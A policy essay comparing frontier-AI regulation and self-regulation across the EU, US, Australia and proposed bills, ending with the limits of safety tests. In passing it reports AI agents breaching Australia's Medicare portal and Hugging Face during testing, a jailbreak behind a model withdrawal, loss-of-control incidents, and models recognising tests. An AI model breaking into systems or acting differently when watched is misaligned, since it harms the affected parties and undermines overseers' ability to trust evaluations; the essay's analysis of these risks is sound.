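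The fines are also too low to change a large developer's decisions by themselves. In the earlier example, a developer stood to lose $200 million by delaying a model. Even if California were certain to catch the developer, it would have to prove 200 violations before the fines matched that loss. A published finding that a developer lied about safety could also drive away customers and strengthen private lawsuits, so the law may deter more than the fines alone would. The European maximum, which rises with a developer's revenue, is a serious penalty even for one breach.

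### How a voluntary code acquired legal effect in Europe

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate" those risks, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but until formal European standards are ready, the Act allows developers to rely on an approved code to demonstrate that they are meeting their duties. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the board of national representatives that advises it accepted the Code as adequate for this purpose.

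Signing the Code simplifies oversight for a developer, because the AI Office then checks mainly whether it is doing what the Code requires. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must show by its own methods that it fulfils them, and the Commission has told such companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing gives no immunity, and a signatory that ignores the Code loses the easiest way to prove that it obeyed the Act.

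The safety chapter is much more specific than the American statutes. A signatory must give the AI Office its safety framework and, before release, a report on each model with systemic risk. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find anyone qualified. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning about it, even if nobody is injured.

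Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

This is a fairly pure form of co-regulation, and it has solved one of the problems that ruined earlier pledges, the lack of penalties. Mistral missed the deadline for the Seoul pledge by more than a year without penalty. If it neglects its duties under the AI Act, the Commission can fine it, demand changes to a model or order it to withdraw the model from the European market.

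### What enforcement there has been

There is no public sign that any authority has fined a developer under the EU's rules for general-purpose models or under SB 53. The lack of EU fines is unsurprising, because the Commission's power to fine began only in August 2026, and models already on sale a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission had also said that during the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

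In February 2026, the Midas Project, the non-profit that had graded companies on the Seoul pledge, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. The dispute shows that rules a company writes for itself are hard to enforce, because the company can defend itself by pointing to their vague wording. A regulator that approved frameworks in advance could insist on clearer wording.

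Outsiders may not hear about other cases for some time. Developers send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

China has enforced its rules far more often. The Cyberspace Administration reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first phase of a 2025 campaign. Many of the cases concerned unregistered services or prohibited content, so they are weak evidence of how China would handle a dangerous frontier model.

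### The federal gap in the United States

Tam describes the Trump administration as largely favouring voluntary, industry-led safeguards, including the White House Accord and a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. Several bipartisan bills would make some safeguards compulsory, but none had become law by late November 2026.

Meanwhile, the administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In the summer of 2025, its allies in Congress proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. But a president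 can't cancel a state law by executive order. Congress has to override it, or a court has to strike it down.

Supporters of an override argue that a developer can't sensibly train one model for California and another for New York, and that fifty different laws would be hardest on small companies. This is a good argument for a single federal law, but a much weaker one for removing state laws before a federal law exists, since most American developers would then have no binding rules. The states' laws are also similar enough that one compliance programme could cover most of them. New York's legislators amended their act largely to bring it closer to California's, and both acts exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties.

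### How the government withdrew Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

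The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, and argued that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back, but the government published no evidence that would let anyone check the company's account.

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. According to Just Security, the department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China.

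It is much less clear whether the department could use one here. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main difficulties. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by users from only certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order covered all foreign nationals. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served.

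The other difficulty is whether anything was exported. Under American rules, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology or source code can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if it is "released" to them. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or code. The Commerce Department had earlier said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

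The government's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay draws a close parallel with ordinary software, where the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was novel and uncertain.

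A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on standards for future releases. A statute might impose similar duties, but these came out of a private negotiation and bind only Anthropic.

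OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

### Australia's plan

Australia is taking the ordinary legislative route. On 10 November 2026, after the breach of its Medicare data portal by an OpenAI agent, the government announced that it would write compulsory rules and create a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by an Australian law firm, lists six proposed duties for frontier companies that want to operate in the country:

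- Maintain security controls throughout development and use.
- Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
- Allow independent evaluation of the models.
- Notify the government rapidly of incidents.
- Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.
- Respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The government has promised "significant penalties" but has not published a draft law, a start date or a definition of a frontier company. It has also not defined "rapidly". The duty to allow independent evaluation would go beyond what California requires, though its value depends on how much access the evaluators get.

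The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review of the breach, including one to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company could commit this offence if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, since intent would be difficult to prove when an AI agent chose the target itself. The review also recommended criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches, according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026).

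Harsh penalties can discourage companies from admitting mistakes, so a parliamentary committee has proposed limits on how regulators may use the information in a company's incident reports. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), on the committee's final report, explains that regulators could not punish a company based on certain reports, but could still investigate independently and punish it for what they found. This seems a sensible compromise, because without such reports the government may never learn that there is anything to investigate.

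### The September statement

Seven weeks before the Australian announcement, Australia had joined an international appeal organised by Finland and Norway. The appeal launched on 21 September with the signatures of 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the European Commission's president (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States and China, which together build most frontier models, did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

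The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", but never mentions a law or a penalty. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call countries together when models reach agreed levels of capability. News reports made the statement sound stronger than it was. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* described it as a call for binding government control to replace corporate self-regulation.

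The leaders' appeal imposes no duties on anyone, though it is evidence that the demand for more public oversight extends well beyond Europe. The cash.ch article *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports a more practical objection from Matthias Spielkamp, director of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already act against the leading companies under European law and existing laws against hacking.

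### The case for direct regulation

The simplest argument for regulation is that companies can't opt out of it. Meta rejected the EU Code and xAI accepted only part of it, but the AI Act applies to both. It also applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, and it generally requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. An industry body has no comparable power over a company that never joins, and that company may be the one taking the greatest risks.

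Legal requirements are less effective than they appear if breaches are hard to detect or carry small penalties. American state law currently has both problems, because states rely largely on what developers report and can fine them very little. Legislators could fix this by raising the fines, widening the definition of an incident and giving somebody the right to inspect. Companies can't easily strengthen a voluntary scheme in the same way, since any of them can refuse the stricter terms and leave.

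Regulation also has more democratic legitimacy than self-regulation. It is a political question how much risk the public should bear in exchange for better medicine or cheaper software, and expertise in machine learning doesn't entitle anyone to settle it for other people. Legislators have to defend their answer in public and can lose their seats over it.

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that much regulation happens out of voters' sight. The Fable 5 order was a confidential letter that cut off users around the world, few of whom could vote in an American election. State laws have a milder version of this problem, because California's voters effectively help set rules for developers' customers in Ohio. Democratic authority therefore depends on governments acting through published laws and giving reasons, and a minister's order has only slightly more of it than a chief executive's decision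 if neither is explained.

### The case against, and the problem of capacity

Laws take a long time to write and enforce. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. In October, Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, criticized international bodies for similar slowness, telling a conference in Singapore that cybersecurity could not be left to "slow-moving, bureaucratized deliberation".

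The delay is a reason to put lasting duties in the statute and leave technical detail to documents that officials can revise more quickly, as the EU did with its Code. California moved much faster than Europe. Its legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the bill took effect a year later, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Spielkamp's suggestion also helps, because prosecutors can investigate a break-in without a new AI statute.

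Expertise is a harder problem. CAISI has a yearly budget of $10 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion brings in in less than five hours. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle research policy and the rest of the AI Act. In Australia, the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do this.

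Britain shows that a government can build a competent testing institute. UK AISI is far better funded than CAISI, and it was among the organisations that spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release. But it tests American models by agreement, and it reportedly lost and later regained access to them. The June order shows how easily access can be lost. Its ban on foreign nationals had no stated exception for an allied government's testers, even though UK AISI had helped look for the weaknesses that worried the US government.

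Governments can buy more expertise. American nuclear plants pay fees that cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, and legislators could fund an AI regulator in the same way. The regulator would still find it difficult to match the salaries developers pay. A law can also leave most of the testing to the companies and have a small public staff check it, as long as the staff are good enough to recognise a bad test.

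Political interference worries people who would otherwise welcome a strong regulator. In the Fable 5 case, the government withdrew a product without published criteria, then decided which organisations could have it back first. An administration could use the same power to punish a company it disliked or reward one that cooperated. CAISI may become more exposed to this pressure. CNA reported that CAISI's officials were to move from the Commerce Department to the White House, which could give them more influence over policy but would also bring them closer to the president's political staff. Evaluators should have some distance from people who may not want them to report that a popular company's model is unsafe.

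Yet the June order is weak evidence against a frontier AI statute, because no such statute existed and officials stretched a law written for other purposes. A frontier AI statute could define what makes a model too dangerous, require officials to give written reasons and allow a quick appeal. The EU's procedure has several such protections. The Commission must let a developer respond before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. These protections only work if the government respects its courts.

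Finally, national laws have limited reach. Australia can bar a company from its market, but that would not stop the company's agents from entering an Australian computer system over the internet, as one did in June. A small country also risks losing useful products. As a partial solution, the Australian committee suggested letting developers that train their models abroad meet the evaluation requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, so that they could use one good evaluation in several countries.

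The United States has far more reach, because so many leading developers are American. Its order in June affected Anthropic's customers everywhere, and Maguire (2026) reports that Australia's financial regulator cited it as a warning about depending on foreign AI providers. American rules would still not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba in China, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. An industry body in San Francisco would face the same limits and, unlike the government, could not close the American market to a company that ignored it.

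## How could industry bodies and governments share the work?

A government could set the safety goal and keep the power to stop a release, while private organisations that it licenses do most of the testing. California passed a voluntary version of this in September 2026, and a bill in Congress would make a stronger version compulsory for the largest developers. The weak point in these designs is the private tester, which the developer usually chooses and pays. Licensing helps only if officials can recognise a lenient tester and take away its licence.

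### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed letting AI companies choose between private regulators. American brokers have no such choice, because FINRA has no rival. The government would decide what result it wants and license several private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one. That regulator would write requirements for its clients, check whether they comply and penalise those that don't. The government would check whether the regulator is achieving the result.

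Suppose a government allowed self-driving taxis at most one serious crash for every ten million kilometres. One private regulator might inspect the taxi companies' software, and another might install its own recorders in the cars. The regulators would compete on price and convenience but not on safety, because a regulator whose clients crashed too often would lose its licence.

In a fuller version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accept that the approach won't work in all circumstances. Catastrophic AI risk is probably one of the hard cases, because a government can't wait for catastrophes to happen and count them, as it can with crashes. Suppose the clients of a careless regulator have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those of a careful regulator have a 0.2% chance. After five years, about 90% of careless regulators would still have a clean record, compared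 with 99% of careful ones. The government would have to judge them by something it could observe sooner, such as whether a second team got the same test results.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on Hadfield and Clark's idea. It argues that AI agents will let small teams do much more of the work of regulation, and that competition between private bodies will help society discover new ways to govern. The first claim may be right. But competition will favour the best methods only if customers want them, and a developer with a launch date may prefer the quickest ones.

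### What California enacted

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state recognise auditors as "independent verification organisations" if they have shown that they can assess an AI system's risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out how auditors can qualify for that title and how they can lose it.

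Each prospective verifier, not the state, proposes the benchmarks and methods for its tests, and the agency decides whether the verifier is competent and independent. A developer may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire a verifier, and a verifier that finds a dangerous flaw can't stop a release. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme a voluntary framework.

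Earlier drafts of the bill went further. In the first AI version collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The next version reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. Legislators later dropped the presumption too.

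By July 2026 the bill instead would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for systems that went well beyond it. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI, from medicine to transport. The final law has no commission. The agency will consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

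A verified firm gains very little legal protection, because in a lawsuit over harm a proper audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law also gives developers few reasons to volunteer for verification, though some customers or insurers may ask for an assessment. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and a developer might choose a verifier that California has recognised to carry them out.

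The two laws do weaken one common objection to compulsory audits, the lack of qualified auditors. Business groups that opposed AB 1405 in 2025 called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it had no proper standards. That argument will be harder to make once California has a register and published criteria.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Unless it passes before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

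The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a "very large" developer to hire a licensed verifier. A developer is "very large" if, over three years, it has had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The bill also sets the standard for a developer's safeguards, which are good enough if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. This standard is very loose, because two honest verifiers could agree on the chance that a model would help someone build a biological weapon and still disagree about whether its medical benefits justified that risk.

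Each verifier would write its own tests and submit them in a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would grant the licence. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this flexibility a strength because Congress would not have to put technical standards into law. The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records, question its staff and examine its systems. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not edit a bad report before officials saw it.

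Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a provisional emergency order that expires after 45 days and a final order that requires written reasons and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

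This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department could not have used an unexplained letter under the export rules to withdraw Fable 5 on those grounds, though it might have claimed other grounds.

In exchange, the bill would stop states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois among those it aims to override. Developers would get a single set of rules, stricter in some ways than California's. For example, any loss of control over a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. But if federal officials enforced the new law weakly, states could no longer compensate with stricter laws.

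### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's principles

In October 2026 Anthropic presented its own draft bill to members of Congress. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access.

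The draft follows a framework that Anthropic published in June and that the Assembly committee's analysis quotes. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and could publish their disagreements with its risk report. The framework also suggests paying them from government money or a pooled fund, so that none would depend on a single developer.

Dario Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", an essay of 30 November. He set out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in Japanese:

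- Companies must assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved third party tests the models and audits the companies. If the risk is unacceptable, the authorities can block release, training or internal use under a clear procedure.
- Companies give embedded evaluators access close to an employee's.
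- A much more capable model can't help to improve the next generation for about 60 to 90 days, and the agency can extend the wait.
- Safety standards depend on what a model can do, and the authorities can block the training or deployment of one that doesn't meet them.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human involvement. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it influenced the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which the new model may still do safety and security research. Amodei wants Congress to set a wait of at least 60 days, so the trial will provide only limited evidence about the drawbacks of a wait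 that long.

A wait that applied only in the United States would also reduce American developers' lead over Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a 90-day wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, it would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime, but the company would face it again with each generation.

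Amodei disagrees with the FRONTIER Act about the role of the states. He wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every rule.

### Where OpenAI and the opponents stand

OpenAI's position is less specific. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that AI companies should "establish common standards for superintelligence" and have safeguards in place before deploying more capable systems. Gupta's account, which draws on CNBC, does not mention who would enforce the standards. But OpenAI has publicly supported some binding rules, including the Illinois audit bill, which Anthropic also backed.

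Jensen Huang's public opposition reportedly helped to stall the draft order on a watchdog. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it would lose sales if training slowed down. But Nvidia also signed the White House Accord, which provides for outside auditors, so Huang may object less to audits than to a body that can compel them.

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a serious objection after the Fable 5 order. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses it with expiry dates, written reasons and court review, and Amodei calls for clear procedures in his essay.

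Le Pogam also expects that rules for frontier companies will protect the incumbents, because they can afford the lawyers. This argument is less convincing for the duty to hire a verifier, since the FRONTIER Act would impose it only on companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI.

Other critics think these plans are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would not rely on private verifiers to decide how much risk was acceptable, but someone would still have to test whether a model was superintelligent.

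| | Regulatory markets | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Government | Nobody; the state sets criteria only for verifiers | Congress, with detailed rules from the Commerce Department | Congress | Congress, with standards that depend on capability |
| Who writes the test? | Private regulators | Verifiers | Verifiers, in a plan the Under Secretary approves | Unclear | Unclear |
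| Who checks? | The private regulator the company has chosen | A verifier, if the developer hires one | A licensed verifier | Independent evaluators | An agency or approved third party, and embedded evaluators |
| Who pays the checker? | The company | The developer | Presumably the developer, which hires it | Unclear; the June framework suggests government or pooled funds | Unclear |
| Who can stop a release? | The private regulator, if the law allows it | Nobody | The Secretary of Commerce | The federal government | The responsible authority |

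### A model fails a week before launch

Suppose a large developer plans to launch a model on 8 March. On 1 March its verifier finds that the model gives expert help with growing a dangerous virus, even with its safeguards on. Fixing this will take six weeks and cost $200 million in lost profit.

In a regulatory market, the outcome depends on the private regulator's rules. If they forbid the launch and the law backs them, the developer has to wait. It could look for a more lenient regulator, but a week is a short time to switch, and the government could ban switching during a safety dispute. If the regulator allowed the launch, the government could later revoke the regulator's licence, but the model would already be on sale.

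SB 813 would not require the developer to do anything. The developer would not even have had to hire a verifier, and without one, a victim's lawyer would have had no failed test to find. Under SB 53, the state could still fine the developer if the developer's own safety framework forbade the launch, unless the developer rewrote the framework first.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have to decide how urgent the danger was. If it had earlier judged the developer's safeguards adequate and now thinks they no longer are, it has seven days to send a supplementary report, so officials might not hear about the problem until launch day. The developer then has until 15 March to describe its response, and the verifier has until 22 March to give an opinion on it. Nothing in this ordinary procedure stops the release, and the developer has until 29 March, three weeks after the launch, to send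 both documents to the Under Secretary.

If the verifier decides that the risk is imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce by 4 March. The Secretary could issue a provisional order the next day, which would last until 19 April, just long enough for the six-week repair. A developer that ignored the order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. At the maximum, 20 days of penalties would equal the $200 million cost of waiting. Breaking its own framework would cost the developer at most $1 million a day for each violation, so a single violation would take at least 200 days to cost as much as waiting.

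The outcome therefore depends on how "imminent" is interpreted, a word that also appears in the reported version of Anthropic's bill. A failed test shows that the model could help an attacker, but not that anyone plans to use it in an attack. Officials could reasonably argue that a model with millions of users will soon reach someone who wants to misuse it. The developer's lawyers would reply that the government has no evidence of any such person. Congress could avoid this argument by defining in advance which test failures count as imminent risks.

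Amodei's fifth principle comes closest to doing so. The authorities could block the model because its safeguards did not match its capabilities, without having to predict an attack. They could also restrict its use inside the company. If the waiting period ran from the end of training, as in Anthropic's trial, a model that finished training on 1 March could not help improve its successor until at least 30 April.

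OpenAI's common standards might lead a careful company to postpone the launch, but OpenAI has not explained who would stop a careless one from going ahead. In the EU, a developer that had signed the Code of Practice would have to give the AI Office a report before release, and the Commission could restrict the model under the AI Act.

### Verifiers who compete by being lenient

A verifier that fails a client's model may lose that client. Suppose a verifier has five clients, each paying $10 million a year, and finds a flaw that one of them wants to hide. Reporting the flaw would cost the verifier $10 million a year. Hiding it would cost $50 million a year if officials found out and revoked its licence. Hiding the flaw therefore pays only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. With two clients, it pays if the chance is below 50%. A verifier with only one client would lose the same $10 million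 whether it reported the flaw or was caught hiding it, so the threat of losing its licence hardly deters it.

Verifiers of frontier AI would have very few potential clients. Probably fewer than ten companies meet the FRONTIER Act's spending and revenue thresholds, and if five verifiers shared them, most would have only one or two. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real-world results. Competition may well produce better methods, but in such a small market each additional verifier makes the others more dependent on their existing clients.

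The best remedy is to stop developers from choosing their verifiers or paying them directly, as the Gujarat reform did with polluting plants. Anthropic's suggestion of a pooled fund would end direct payment but leave the choice of verifier to the developer. SB 813 would change neither. It bans payment by results, but a developer could still pay its verifier directly and pick a different one the next year.

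Even a respected evaluator can depend on the company it examines. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR still published unflattering findings, but if a government fund covered such costs, evaluators would not need to ask the company for help.

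The FRONTIER Act relies more on punishment. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved had inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception rewards verifiers for reporting weaknesses, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can imagine. Officials could also order a new assessment to check the first verifier's findings. This power could be more useful than revocation because officials could use it before anything went wrong.

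Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that a determined company could easily manipulate any required risk report. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. An outside verifier with full access should notice if the official document differs from what the company does. But Mowshowitz reports that the developers are not giving embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A statutory right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would let an evaluator insist on getting it.

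### Legal protection for a weak certificate

The early drafts of SB 813 would have made leniency more profitable for verifiers. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance of owing $1 billion in damages for carelessly releasing a model. A certificate that blocked such claims completely would be worth up to $100 million to the developer, far more than a verifier's fee. Developers would look for the verifier most likely to grant the certificate, and victims would bear the cost if it was wrong.

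Supporters of such protection can argue that few companies would volunteer for a demanding assessment without it. This is a problem for SB 813 as enacted, but a legislature can solve it by making the assessment compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers. Immunity would then be unnecessary as an incentive. If a legislature still preferred a voluntary scheme, the presumption in the second draft would be safer than a complete defence, because a victim could rebut it by showing that the developer had been careless.

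The FRONTIER Act would protect the verifiers instead. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. The immunity has a practical justification, since a small non-profit could not pay $1 billion in damages and might never find an insurer. But it would also protect a verifier that was merely careless, leaving the loss of its licence as the main penalty. Congress could instead cap a careless verifier's liability at a few times its annual fees, which would be easier to insure and would still give it a financial reason to do the tests properly.

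## What can safety tests of frontier models not yet show?

Safety tests can show that a frontier model is able to do something dangerous, but they can't yet show that it is unable to, or that it will behave in ordinary use as it did in the test. For long tasks, the results are so uncertain that the choice of scoring rule can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Recent models are also increasingly good at recognising tests. More money and better access would fix some of these problems fairly quickly, but others need methods that nobody has invented.

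Self-regulation and government regulation depend on the same measurements. A company's safety framework does not help if nobody can tell whether a model has reached the level that requires extra safeguards, and neither does a law that enforces the framework, such as SB 53. SAFA's auditors and the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would face the same problem. Stronger legal powers would not correct a bad test, and officials might use them to enforce the wrong result.

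### From a test result to a safety claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model would not help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. It needs tasks that can stand in for the real work, such as written questions about laboratory methods. It then tries to draw out the model's full ability by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and plenty of computing time, a step researchers call elicitation. It scores the answers and compares the score with a threshold. Finally, it infers what would happen if millions of people used the model.

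A claim that tests show a model is safe can fail in several ways. The developer may have studied the wrong risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills, so the evaluation itself caused the harm. The test questions may be much easier than laboratory work, or the answers may be marked wrongly. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look incapable. The developer's risk threshold may have little connection to the point at which people get hurt, and users may do things the testers never tried.

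A single success proves that a model can do a task, but even a hundred failures do not prove that it cannot, because the testers may have used the wrong instructions.

### The shortage of long tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do by themselves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an agent should complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs.

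METR gives a model each task several times, marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results. The curve that METR (2026) describes in an analysis of its modelling assumptions can be written as:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and *β* measures how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

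Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures imply a *β* of about 0.58, at which the model would still complete about 28% of tasks that take a person 24 hours. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours may therefore still complete some day-long tasks, and someone who can run it many times may need only one success.

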